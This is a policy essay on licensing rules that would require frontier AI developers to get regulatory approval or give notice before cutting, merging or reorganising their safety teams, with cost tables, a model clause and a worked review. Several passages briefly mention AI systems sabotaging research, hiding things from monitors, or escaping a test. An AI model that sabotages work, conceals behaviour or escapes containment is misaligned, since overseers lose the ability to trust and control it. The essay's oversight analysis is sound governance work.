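Hardly anyone has argued in print for or against making AI developers get approval to reorganise their safety staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, come closest. They want to regulate large developers, such as those that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, instead of particular models. One of their reasons is that some risks do not come from a model's features. They give the example of a developer that "secretly or opaquely abolishes a core internal governance mechanism", which a rule about models would not cover.

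Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare AI with banking. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a medicine already on the market does not usually become riskier because of something its manufacturer does. This is a good argument for regulating how a developer is run. But they do not endorse any specific requirement, and a duty to disclose would be enough to deal with secrecy.

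Most of the debate about government approval concerns models. Smith (2024) called for licensing throughout the AI life cycle after OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to give the government power to block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national rules based on capability. Neither company's proposal would clearly apply to a reorganisation such as a merger of two departments.

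Other proposals would let an outsider notice a weakened team. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want a named person to answer for each consequential decision and a supervisor to have authority to stop it. They would start with publication, because one laboratory can do that alone, and leave contracts and laws for later. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for independent examiners inside developers, modelled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants.

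A company could then organise its staff as it liked, because an independent supervisor or examiner would be watching the results. However, the supervisor or examiner would rely on the company's own testers for much of the evidence. If the testing gets worse, the supervisor may have the power to stop a release but lack the evidence to justify using it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the same weakness.

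### Testing the case for approval

Prior approval is worth the burden it imposes only if safety capability is easier to lose than to rebuild, companies bear only part of the risk, outsiders would otherwise learn of a reorganisation too late, and a regulator can tell a harmful change from a useful one.

A company can break up a testing team in an afternoon, and the accident inquiries suggest that lost knowledge does the most damage. Nobody has published good evidence on how long an AI developer needs to rebuild such a team. OpenAI went about ten months without a single head of Preparedness before it hired one from Anthropic, but it may not have been looking for most of that time. A rich developer can hire quickly, and AI agents may take over some of the tests. The premise that reorganisations are hard to reverse is convincing for disbanding a team or cutting it deeply, but weaker for a new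 reporting line, which the company could reverse in a day. But even a brief loss of independence can matter if the company releases a dangerous model in the meantime.

The second premise is easier to defend. Suppose a staff cut saves a developer $10 million a year but adds a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year, so the cut is a net loss for society. If the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, because it would go bankrupt or victims could not prove their case, its own expected loss is $2 million a year and the cut looks profitable. Hausman's study of reactors suggests that companies have other reasons to be careful, but these would have to outweigh the remaining $8 million a year to deter the cut.

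Making developers pay for more of the damage would reduce this problem without any review of their staffing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes partly the opposite. Developers could choose to be certified by government-licensed private bodies, and would gain protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. A private body could withdraw that protection from a developer that broke its standards. The threat of losing it would have to replace the fear of being sued, so the body would need to notice when a developer's safety work got worse.

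There is strong evidence that outsiders learn about reorganisations too late. Of the eight changes at OpenAI and Google listed earlier, the public learned of only one from a company announcement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that no accountability mechanism was triggered when OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, and that developers have no forum where they must justify safety decisions. But learning too late is mainly a reason to require prior notice. It is a reason to require approval only if officials notified in time could not otherwise stop a harmful change.

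The weakest premise is that a regulator can tell which changes are harmful. The NRC admitted in 1999 that nobody could reliably predict how an organisational change would affect a plant's safety equipment. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, identify the conditions that drug approval depends on and doubt that AI models meet them well. Changes to safety teams meet them even less well, in two respects. Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have statistics for measuring them, but there is no similar way to measure the harm from merging two teams. Drug trials are also hard to hide, whereas a company can quietly give its testers less time with each model.

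AI suits an approval requirement in one respect. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work better in an industry with few firms, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. A drug company also has good reason to avoid antagonising a regulator whose approval it will need for its next product. If the same agency licensed AI developers and reviewed their models, developers might take even a polite question in response to a notice very seriously.

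Drug regulators also make companies produce the evidence used to decide on their applications. An AI developer could likewise have the old team and the merged department test the same model separately, then send the regulator both sets of results. These would be better evidence than a memo about closer integration, though they would not show how the department would behave under pressure two years later.

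A regulator can also check simpler facts, such as whether each safety function still has a competent person responsible for it, when the testers will receive new models, and who can overrule the testers. The case for prior approval is strongest where these facts would largely settle whether the reorganisation should go ahead.

### Objections and replies

AI developers say they need to reorganise quickly. OpenAI's Mark Chen justified the July 2026 merger partly by the shorter time between models, and a 45-day review could take longer than the gap between two releases. Delay is most worrying when a company is responding to a danger, as OpenAI may have been when it changed Preparedness after the Hugging Face attack. The rule could let urgent changes take effect immediately if the company told the regulator the same day and made sure the old arrangement could be restored. It could also exempt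 changes that only add staff, money or authority. Ordinary cuts would still have to wait, but they are less often urgent.

A second objection is that merging safety and research teams can improve safety, so a regulator that treated every merger as a loss would block some improvements. The best reply is that the regulator could approve a merger if the company showed that its testers would see models earlier and could still delay a release. But officials have a reason to be too cautious. People will blame them if they approve a merger and an accident follows, whereas few people will notice an accident that a refused merger would have prevented.

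Critics also doubt that governments have the necessary expertise. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023) warned that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear standards, which would take months or years to establish. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that if developers cannot predict or eliminate their own models' failures, it is unclear how a government programme could certify a model as safe. It adds that a certificate could reduce some risks but would give at most a false sense of security.

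These criticisms apply mainly to judging models. An official who checks whether a head of product can overrule the testers needs documents and interviews more than deep knowledge of machine learning. Judging whether 24 testers can do the work of 40 is much harder, and the regulator would probably need outside experts. The point about false security also applies to reorganisations, because a company could cite the approval in its defence after an accident. The statute should therefore state that approval does not relieve the company of its duty to stay safe.

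An approval rule might also preserve teams that do little good. A manager who wants to replace a weak testing team with a better one may decide that applying is too much trouble. Protecting the function rather than the team itself would help, since the company could close the team once somebody else was ready to do the work. But a company could struggle to prove that a function was useless, and the regulator might make it keep paying for an outdated test.

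The remaining objection is about the regulator's motives. An agency captured by the industry would approve almost everything, while one directed by politicians could favour some developers over others, as Conner fears. AEI adds that large developers can absorb the costs of government approval more easily than startups. Applying the rule only to the largest developers would remove most of that disadvantage for startups.

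A Lawfare article on a possible self-regulatory organisation for AI argues that careful design of the body's governance can limit both capture and stifling rules. Such a body makes binding rules for its member companies under a government agency's supervision, and members can appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would similarly help when regulators review reorganisations.

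The choice of control also affects which kind of bad regulator does more damage. Under prior approval, a hostile official can hurt a company by not answering. Under an objection period, that official must object and give reasons that a court can review. However, an objection period also lets a captured agency allow a harmful change without signing anything. A country more worried about political interference should therefore lean towards an objection period, and one more worried about capture towards prior approval.

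### The incentive to promise less

A company that needs approval to reduce its commitments has a reason to make fewer of them. SB 53 and the US nuclear rule both create this incentive, and prior approval would strengthen it because a careless promise could delay a reorganisation for months.

Developers already weaken their promises without such a rule. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, found that one threshold used to apply to AI that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development. The later version applies only to AI that "has been used" in this way, so it excludes a model that could do so but has not yet done so. Another framework no longer includes a test for models with at least four times the effective compute, and the study found no explanation from the developer.

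According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and no outside standard prevented this. An approval rule would make such reductions harder, but it might also lead developers to promise less at the start. Whether the public gained would depend mostly on how much the licence required every developer to promise.

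The same incentive could stop companies from founding teams. Suppose a developer is considering a ten-person team to study a new risk and thinks the idea has a one in three chance of working. If it can close the team freely, it loses about a year's work if the idea fails. If the regulator could refuse the closure, the developer might have to fund the failed team for years, so it may never start one. The rule could let companies register a trial team with an end date, after which the team would close without approval unless the company had given it a function the licence required.

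If the regulator binds companies to voluntary work above the minimum, they will offer less of it, but if they can drop it freely, the rule protects only the minimum. A reasonable compromise is to require approval for reducing work required by the licence, and only notice for dropping voluntary work. The public would then learn that a company had scaled back its voluntary work, without the company being punished for having offered it.

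### Legal limits

The law on approving AI developers' staff changes is largely untested. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that approval rules for frontier AI would be constitutional in the United States, partly because the procedures would protect aggrieved developers even if the First Amendment's free speech protections covered language models. But the paper discusses approval of a product, and no American court appears to have decided whether a regulator may require approval for an AI developer's reorganisations.

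The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a law to give people fair warning of what it forbids. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that it applies this test less strictly to economic regulation, partly because businesses can consult the law in advance and may be able to ask officials to clarify it. A duty to get approval for any change that "weakens safety culture" would still be open to challenge as too vague. It would be much safer to list the changes that need approval, such as disbanding a team, cutting it by more than a stated share or changing its reporting line.

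The federal Administrative Procedure Act treats an agency's approval as a form of licence and requires agencies to complete licensing proceedings within a reasonable time. A federal regulator therefore could not lawfully ignore an application forever. But suing to force a decision could take longer than waiting for one, which is a good reason to put a deadline in the statute that requires approval.

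European law offers a closer precedent. Greek law let the authorities refuse permission for large layoffs (collective redundancies), and the cement producer AGET Iraklis challenged it. Advocate General Wahl, an adviser to the EU's highest court, argued that such a rule "directly interferes with the internal organisation of undertakings", as EU Law Analysis (2016) reports. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-201/15* (2016) held that a state may in principle oppose redundancies to protect workers, but must balance this against companies' freedom to do business and may not use general and imprecise criteria. Preventing catastrophic accidents is probably a stronger justification than protecting jobs, but the court has not considered that justification for AI developers, and a vague test could fail for the same reason as the Greek one.

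Employment law raises more practical problems. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason. A licence condition could limit that freedom without giving any tester a right to keep a particular job. It would need an exception for dismissals for misconduct, and safeguards to stop companies using that exception to remove critics. In the EU, employers must consult staff about collective redundancies. If the regulator approves a plan before the consultation, the consultation may look pointless, but if the regulator waits until afterwards, staff spend longer in uncertainty. The two processes should therefore run at the same time.

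Company law gives directors broad authority over internal organisation. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the board manages the company or directs its management. That authority does not let directors break other laws, so a valid federal licence condition would limit their choices much as workplace safety rules do. A condition imposed by a state other than Delaware is less certain to bind them. American courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, meaning relations among the company, its directors, officers and shareholders. A testing team's place in the company probably falls outside this principle. But if California required a Delaware company to create a board committee to which its head of safety reports, the company would have a better argument that Delaware law applies instead.

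### What reviews might cost

Suppose a developer makes 12 safety-related changes a year, three of which need a 45-day review. All figures here are hypothetical. Each application takes 200 hours at $200 an hour, or $40,000. Two hundred hours is a generous allowance, since the NRC estimated in 1999 that its exemptions would save an average of 40 hours of paperwork per filing. Each day of delay costs $20,000 in duplicated work and postponed benefits, and a change that needs only notice costs $5,000.

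One review then costs $940,000, of which $900,000 is the cost of waiting. Three reviews and nine notices cost about $2.9 million a year. TNW put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion in August 2026, and a company with that much revenue would pay less than 0.01% of it.

The result depends heavily on the trigger. Suppose the most serious of the 12 changes has a one in five chance of being harmful, the next two have a one in 20 chance each, and the other nine one in 100 each. Suppose officials stop half of the harmful changes they review. The last column shows the extra cost of widening the trigger per additional harmful change stopped. The first row compares the narrowest trigger with notice alone.

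| Trigger for review | Reviews a year | Total days of delay | Yearly cost | Harmful changes stopped a year | Extra cost per extra harmful change stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disbanding a team or reducing its independence | 1 | 45 | $1.0 million | 0.10 | $9 million |
| The above, plus large staff cuts | 3 | 135 | $2.9 million | 0.15 | $37 million |
| Every safety-related change | 12 | 540 | $11.3 million | 0.195 | $187 million |

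Reviewing everything is much less efficient because most of the extra changes reviewed are harmless. This result depends on the example's assumptions, which are plausible if officials can identify the riskier changes in advance. If officials stopped only one in ten harmful changes instead of half, every figure in the last column would be five times as high. The example also leaves out the harm done when officials refuse a useful change.

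Timing matters about as much as the trigger. If the company files each of the three applications 30 days before it wants to make the change, each review delays the change by only 15 days and the yearly cost falls to about $1.1 million. If the regulator instead takes 90 days and the company has not planned ahead, the cost rises to about $5.6 million.

Losing staff may be a more serious problem than the expense of a review. Testers who hear that their team might close can spend the 45 days looking for other jobs, so a long review could empty the team it was meant to protect. A short deadline would help, as would a promise from the company to keep those staff at least until the decision.

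### Matching the control to the change

Prior approval seems justified for three kinds of change: ending a required safety function, disbanding a team before someone competent can take over its work, and letting people responsible for cost, schedule or sales overrule safety staff. These changes can do serious damage before anyone notices, and a regulator can check the main facts. OpenAI's July merger would have been a borderline case, because Glaese came from alignment but became responsible for research as well as safety.

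An objection period suits large staff cuts and mergers that keep every function and its independence. Officials can stop a clearly bad plan, but their uncertainty about the right number of testers does not hold the company up indefinitely. They should be able to clear easy cases early, and the period should not start until the application is complete. Smaller changes need only notice, and the least important could be listed in a regular report.

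All of this assumes the regulator has enough staff to read what it receives. A new agency with ten officials would do better to begin with prior notice and a power to halt a change, similar to the one in Britain's nuclear licence condition. It could require prior approval for the most serious changes once it had seen enough reorganisations to recognise a bad one.

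## Writing the licence condition

Once a legislature has chosen this mix of controls, the drafter of the licence condition must specify what the developer may not weaken, how much weakening is prohibited, and the baseline for measuring it.

### What to protect

The condition should start with the safety functions and describe each by its result. An inspector can check whether a company has met a duty such as "Before every release decision, find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon." "Maintain a Preparedness team" is much weaker, because a company could keep the team and give it no work.

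A rule about named teams would also lead to arguments about words, such as whether OpenAI "disbanded" Preparedness in 2026. A company could avoid the rule by renaming its teams, or by never giving its testers a team name.

The people who perform a function need the authority to act on what they find. The licence should record who may delay a release or stop a test, and who can overrule them. It should record the reporting line separately, because a manager with no formal power to overrule a tester may still decide the tester's pay.

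Skills and staff numbers need separate entries too. Twenty-four testers may be enough for the work, but not if the company's only microbiologist has left.

Compute matters about as much as staff. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If safety testing followed the same equation, cutting 40 testers to 24 would reduce their output by 24%. Keeping all 40 but halving their compute would reduce it by 27%, and doing both would reduce it by 45%. The equation describes software progress, so the exact numbers may be wrong for testing, but a condition that protected only staff would still let a developer substantially reduce testing by cutting compute.

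Finally, testers need access to models and information. A licence might require that they receive each new model at least 21 days before the release decision and can read its training records. A company that cuts the 21 days to seven weakens the testing function, even if nobody's job changes.

### A baseline for 120 safety staff

The organisational baseline records these items. The baseline below is for a hypothetical developer with 120 safety staff, including the 40 testers from earlier examples. All its figures are illustrative.

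| Safety function | Staff now | Minimum posts | Single point of dependence | Share of research and development compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 40 | 32 | The only microbiologist | 2.5% |
| Building and sealing test environments | 8 | 6 | The only engineer who understands the shared software server | 0.5% |
| Alignment research | 28 | 20 | None | 4% |
| Safeguards | 20 | 16 | The engineer who maintains the misuse filters | 1% |
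| Monitoring and incident response | 16 | 14 | None | Counted separately |
| Advice on release decisions | 8 | 6 | The head, who alone can delay a release | Negligible |
| Total | 120 | 94 | Four people | 8% |

The company has to justify each minimum, since low minimums would give it more freedom. The minimum for monitoring is the easiest to calculate. If two people must be on duty at all times, the company needs to cover 336 hours a week. Someone who works 40 hours a week and is available for 75% of them covers 30 hours, so the rota needs 11.2 people, or 12 in practice. Adding two investigators brings the minimum to 14. Alignment research has no rota, and its minimum of 20 is mostly a judgement about which projects the company must be able to run.

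The condition could give the company six months to train a deputy for each of the four single points of dependence. The head of release advice needs one immediately, because otherwise nobody could delay a release while the head was on holiday.

For comparison with the illustrative 8%, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute on 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week is too short a period for a licence, because companies can move compute between projects within days. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, and about 85% of the lost compute went to other models, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A licence should therefore use a quarterly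 average, so that a company cannot pick a favourable week.

Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That is true of total compute, but the share used for safety is harder to verify because someone has to decide which work counts as safety, and a company could label ordinary training as alignment research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every workload with its computing hours, user, model and data, and then classify it as capabilities research or something else. They argue that companies could game this basic method, but stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of a company's total compute, the possible error is at least as large as Anthropic's whole safety share.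 Auditors would then have to examine each workload labelled as safety, which may be feasible because there are far fewer of these than other workloads.

A growing company's safety share can also fall without any cut, as the Superalignment pledge would have allowed. This may be harmless for a fixed set of tests but serious for alignment research, which has to keep up with larger models. The licence should therefore require the company to explain a falling share, but to seek approval only if the share goes below a stated minimum, say 5%. Monitoring needs its own ratio because its workload grows with use of the monitored models.

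### Three classes of change

The condition can sort changes into three classes. Nobody has measured how large a staff cut an AI developer can safely make, so the 10% threshold is a judgement, and the regulator should be able to revise it.

| Class | What the developer must do | Changes in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | Enter the change in a register and send the register to the regulator every quarter | Losing up to 10% of a function's staff; appointing managers below the head of a function; rearranging work within a safety team |
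| Prior notice | Tell the regulator 30 days before; the regulator may stop a merger, move or reduction during that time | Merging or moving a team; losing more than 10% of staff or compute share while staying above the minimums; giving testers less time with models; replacing the head of a function; handing work to contractors or AI agents |
| Prior approval | Wait until the regulator agrees | Ending a function; disbanding a team before a competent successor has taken over; letting people responsible for cost, schedule or sales overrule safety staff; going below a minimum or lowering it |

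The licence condition must require a company to get approval before lowering a minimum staffing level. Otherwise, the company could lower the minimum for its testing team from 32 people to 20 in January, then cut the team to 24 in February without breaching the condition.

Each percentage should apply to one named quantity, unlike the ambiguous 15% in California's refinery rule. The text should include the example that a 10% fall in a compute share of 8% means a fall to 7.2%, so that nobody reads 10% as ten percentage points. Percentages also work badly for small groups. If one of the eight people who build test environments leaves, that is a 12.5% loss, so the staff threshold should apply only when at least two people leave.

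Some changes can be exempt even from the register, as long as every minimum still holds:

- adding staff, compute or authority;
- changing names and job titles without changing duties;
- replacing one qualified person with another, except the head of a function;
- covering an absence of up to four weeks;
- closing a trial team on an end date that the company registered when it set the team up.

The proviso about minimums closes the gap in the US nuclear exemption for reorganisations.

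The condition could allow immediate dismissal for misconduct if the company sends its reasons to the regulator within two working days and does not abolish the post.

### Adding up small cuts

A threshold for single changes is easy to evade. Suppose the developer cuts its 120 safety staff by 8% three times. Each cut is below the 10% trigger, but together they leave:

0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.779

The cuts reduce the staff from 120 to about 110, then 102, then 93, a total fall of 22.1%. Since the minimums for each function add up to 94, at least one function must now be below its minimum, and the regulator has received no notice of any of the cuts.

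Under a cumulative rule, the company measures every reduction from the last baseline that the regulator accepted. The company still only has to record the first cut in the register, provided no single function loses too many people. The second cut brings the total loss to about 15%, so the company must notify the regulator. The third needs the regulator's approval because it takes the company below a minimum.

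A rule that counted only cuts made in the previous 12 months would be weaker, because a company could cut 8% of its safety staff every 13 months and, after five such cuts, have lost 34% of them in under five years. The reference point should also stay the same after a notice, even if the regulator raised no objection. If each notice reset it, the company could start counting from zero after every cut.

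The calculation has to cover each function as well as the total. If all ten people in the first cut came from monitoring, the company would lose only 8.3% of its safety staff but 62.5% of its monitoring staff. The company should also count any post it has left empty for more than 90 days.

A company that hires above its baseline should not have to keep the extra staff for ever. If a developer with a baseline of 120 people grows to 150 and later returns to 120, it still has the staffing level the regulator accepted. The public loses some protection when the extra staff go, but making every new post permanent would discourage hiring.

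### When AI agents do part of the work

AI agents make staff numbers a less reliable measure. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Success rates are more informative. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

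A regulator should ask for evidence about each function and ignore company-wide averages, because coding agents' success rates differ widely between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Even the 79% does not apply directly to the monitoring function in the baseline, because noticing that a training run has stalled is easier than noticing that a model is hiding something.

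Developers will be tempted to replace people with agents. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The same cut would reduce the team of 40 testers to 24. But The Rundown AI notes that people interviewed for the same study also complained about the agents' research judgement, and a preference in a survey is weak evidence that a smaller team would do the work well.

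A licence could measure automated safety work by its output, its coverage or the quality of human review. Output, such as the number of tests run, is the easiest to count but the least useful, because an agent can run nearly the same test thousands of times. Coverage is the share of necessary tests that someone has run. Suppose a developer has five models and a list of 20 threats to test each one against, which makes 100 combinations. The old team of 40 people tested 90 of them. The new team of 24, with agents, runs six times as many tests but covers only 70 combinations. However, the list of threats needs regular revision, and a company can tick off a combination with a superficial test.

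Human review is the hardest to measure and probably the most important. Suppose the 40 testers each spent 20 hours a week reviewing results, and the team produced 2,000 results a week, which gave them 24 minutes for each. If 24 testers working the same hours now share 12,000 results, they have 2.4 minutes for each, and many will approve whatever the agent concluded. A company could reasonably have people read only the unusual results, but then it depends on an agent to recognise which results are unusual.

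*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, several of which would help here. One is the proportion of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how closely people reviewed it. Another is how often, in an experiment, the company's checks catch an AI system that staff have instructed to sabotage research. A regulator could adapt the second metric by having someone plant 50 false results among the agents' reports. If the old team caught 45 and the new team catches 30, the new arrangement is worse, even if it runs more tests.

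Chan and colleagues expect both metrics to take considerable effort. They think it is easier to record how researchers spend their time and which actions AI systems may take without human approval. A new regulator could start with those two records and add planted errors once developers have the tools.

Automation could strengthen safety work as well as weaken it. Agents leave detailed logs and can free staff from routine coding to spend more time on review. But Chan and colleagues also warn that a developer with fewer researchers has fewer people available for oversight, and that researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. The minimum posts should therefore remain until a developer has shown, function by function, that it needs fewer people. A developer that automates well could use its results on coverage and planted errors to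 get a lower minimum approved.

### A model clause

The following clause puts these choices into a form that a legislature or regulator could adapt.

1. The developer must perform every safety function in its accepted baseline, with at least the posts, skills, authority, compute and access that the baseline requires, whatever it calls the teams concerned.
2. The developer may not do any of the following without the regulator's written approval: (a) end a safety function, or disband a team before a competent successor has taken over its functions; (b) let anyone responsible for cost, schedule or sales overrule safety staff, or remove their power to delay or stop work; (c) go below a minimum in the baseline, or lower one.
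3. The developer must give 30 days' notice before it (a) merges or moves a safety team; (b) reduces the staff or compute share of a function, or of all functions together, by more than 10%; (c) reduces safety staff's access to models or information; (d) replaces the head of a function; or (e) transfers safety work to contractors or AI agents. The regulator may stop a change under (a), (b) or (c) within the 30 days by giving written reasons.
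4. The developer must measure reductions from the last baseline that the regulator accepted, and must count every post that it has abolished or left empty for more than 90 days. A reduction of one person in a function does not by itself require notice.
5. Before AI agents replace staff, the developer must run the old and new arrangements side by side and show that coverage and the detection of planted errors have not fallen.
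6. The developer must record all other changes and report them every quarter, except those on the published list of exemptions.
7. In an emergency, the developer may make a change immediately if it tells the regulator the same day and can restore the previous arrangement.
8. If a change could belong to two classes, the stricter one applies.

The first paragraph imposes a continuing duty to remain capable, like the one that opens the British condition. "Competent successor" is the vaguest term in the clause, so the published guidance should define it, for example as someone who has the skills listed in the baseline and has completed one full round of the work.

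### Testing the clause on past cases

The table applies the clause to five reorganisations, as if OpenAI and Google had held licences at the time and their baselines had listed the functions their teams appeared to perform.

| Case | Class | Why | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2024 | Probably prior approval | OpenAI dissolved the team within days of its leaders' resignations, so successors had little time to take over | Whether Schulman's researchers were ready; how many staff stayed; how much compute they had before and after |
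| Mission Alignment, 2026 | Record only, if the team mainly promoted OpenAI's mission | Seven people moved, and their work may not have been a safety function | What the seven did; who, if anyone, continued it |
| Safety and research merger, 2026 | Prior notice, or prior approval if research managers gained the power to overrule safety staff | The teams continued under a vice-president responsible for both | Who could delay a release before and after; where the head of safety systems had reported |
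| Preparedness, 2026 | At least prior notice | The head changed on either account; the Financial Times also reported that the work was split up | Who belonged to the team in June and August; who assessed combined risks afterwards |
| Google's responsibility team, 2026 | Prior notice | About 90 people moved to the global affairs division | Whether they kept their access to unreleased models; who could alter or withhold their findings |

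Sutskever and Leike could still have left OpenAI under the clause, but the company would have had to keep the remaining researchers and their compute in place while it found new leaders, or explain to the regulator why other groups could already do the work. If Schulman's researchers had been ready to do the work, the dissolution would have counted as a merger and required only notice. The baseline would also have fixed the amount and delivery date of the promised compute.

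OpenAI would have had to notify the regulator even if only the leader of Preparedness had changed. It would have needed approval if the change left nobody able to assess biological, cyber and self-improvement risks together, and the baseline listed that as a function. Because of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI might instead have relied on the emergency provision in paragraph 7. The regulator could have applied these rules without deciding whether OpenAI had "disbanded" Preparedness.

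The July merger shows that "schedule" needs a definition. A vice-president of research may have no sales target and still be under pressure to finish training a model by a certain date. If the word covers the timetable for training as well as for release, Glaese would probably count as responsible for schedule, and OpenAI would have needed approval unless safety staff could take concerns to someone above her. The wider definition seems better, because a late test result can delay training as easily as a launch. TNW reported that Jain was interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent one, so the company would have had to give notice of that later appointment too.

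The Google case shows a gap in the clause. The global affairs division is not obviously responsible for cost, schedule or sales, so paragraph 2(b) would not stop its managers from overruling a researcher who found that a model could help with biological weapons. Adding "lobbying or public relations" to the paragraph would close the gap. Google would then have needed approval for the move, unless it had guaranteed the team's right to report its findings unchanged to someone outside the division.

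## Reviewing applications and catching unreported changes

The model clause works only if officials can judge applications well and notice when a company has failed to file one. The hardest applications to judge are probably those in which nobody loses a job and the company has a respectable reason for the change, as OpenAI had for its July 2026 merger.

### An application to move safety staff into research

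A hypothetical developer has 120 safety staff under a head of safety, who reports to the chief executive. Within that group, the head of release advice can delay a release, and only the chief executive can overrule the delay. The company now wants the head of safety to report to the head of research. It needs prior approval for this change because the head of research has to finish training on schedule.

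| Item in the filing | What the company writes | What officials check |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new structure | The head of safety moves from the chief executive to the head of research; no posts go | Who sets pay, budgets and promotions in each structure |
| Reason | Testers would see models during training, not just 21 days before a release decision | Whether the company could give them this access without the move |
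| Safety functions | All six keep their staff, leaders and compute | Each function against its minimum in the baseline |
| Power to delay a release | Stays with the head of release advice, but the head of research settles disagreements | Past delays, and who opposed them |
| Risks | Researchers may press testers to soften results | Whether the precautions would stop this |
| Transition | The move takes effect on 1 March | Whether the company could reverse it quickly |
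| Dissenting views | Eleven employees object | The full objections, and interviews with the people who wrote them |

The company should have to show that no safety function will get materially worse, and that nobody responsible for cost, schedule or sales will gain control over a safety decision. If the company had to prove that a reorganisation would improve safety, the regulator would block many harmless ones. Nearly every reorganisation would pass if the regulator had to prove harm, because nobody can calculate the effect of a new reporting line.

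The company files on Monday 4 January 2027. Officials have five working days to check that nothing is missing, and they find that the company's lawyers have summarised the objections instead of attaching them. The company sends the full text on 11 January, which starts a 45-day period ending on 25 February. Officials send written questions in the first two weeks and interview staff in the next two. They hire an outside expert at the company's expense, as California may do when it reviews OpenAI. On 10 February they send a draft decision to the company and the objectors, who have a week to reply.

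If the company answers a question three days late, the regulator gets three more days to decide. If the regulator misses the deadline, the company can ask a court to order a decision.

The release records are the most useful evidence. The company planned nine releases in the past two years, and the head of release advice delayed three of them. The head of research opposed two of those delays, but the chief executive upheld both. During one of these two delays, testers found that the model would help with a cyberattack it was supposed to refuse. Under the proposed structure, the head of research would have settled both disputes, and the model could have been released before testers found the problem. This is only one case, so the sample is small.

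Some of the eleven objectors simply dislike the head of research. But two testers separately say that researchers asked them to leave a failed test out of a summary, and according to the test logs, one summary did omit it.

### The decision

The officials approve the move for 112 of the 120 people. They refuse it for the eight release advisers, who will report directly to the chief executive. The testers stand to gain from seeing models earlier, no function loses staff or compute, and the company could restore the old reporting line in a day. But the head of research should not decide whether a release waits for safety reasons. The approval carries four conditions:

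- For the next two releases, the old and new reporting lines run in parallel. Testers send their raw results to the advisers and to research at the same time, and the outside expert compares those results with the summaries that researchers write.
- The head of release advice may go straight to the board's safety committee, which sets that person's pay and must agree to any dismissal.
- Monitoring staff may stop a test without asking anyone in research.
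- After six months, the company reports how early testers received each model, which tests they wanted but could not run, and how many of them have left.

If testers are not getting models any earlier by then, the move has not achieved its purpose and the company must restore the old reporting line.

The chief executive could give testers earlier access immediately without moving anyone, which weakens the company's case. But the regulator has to decide whether the new structure is safe enough, and officials who refused every change that had a better alternative would end up running the company.

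The officials would refuse the whole move if they learned that the head of research could edit or withhold test results before the advisers saw them. The advisers could still delay a release, but the person they might need to oppose would control their evidence. The officials can check this by looking at who has permission to change files in the system that stores the results.

### Urgent changes, confidentiality and appeals

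The clause's emergency provision lets a company reorganise its safety teams before getting approval. For example, if a model escapes from a test, the company can put its head of security in charge of all testing the same day. The regulator should then require a full application within ten working days, and the emergency arrangement should lapse after 45 days unless the regulator has approved it. A launch date or a budget shortfall should not count as an emergency, because managers can usually foresee both.

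An application may reveal which tests a model failed, which could help attackers, or identify the only employee who understands a safeguard, which could help rival recruiters. The regulator should keep such details secret. It should still publish the type of change, its decision, its reasons and any conditions, so that others can check whether it treats companies alike. The affected staff need to see the plan when the company files it so that they can raise objections.

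The company should be able to appeal on the grounds that the regulator misread the law, ignored evidence or gave inadequate reasons. American courts already review agencies' decisions for roughly these faults. Judges should not decide for themselves whether eight advisers are enough. The old structure should stay in place during the appeal, because a court could not easily reassemble a team that the company had broken up. If every objecting employee could appeal too, one person could hold up a reorganisation for months. It seems enough to let objectors comment on the draft and make the regulator answer them in writing.

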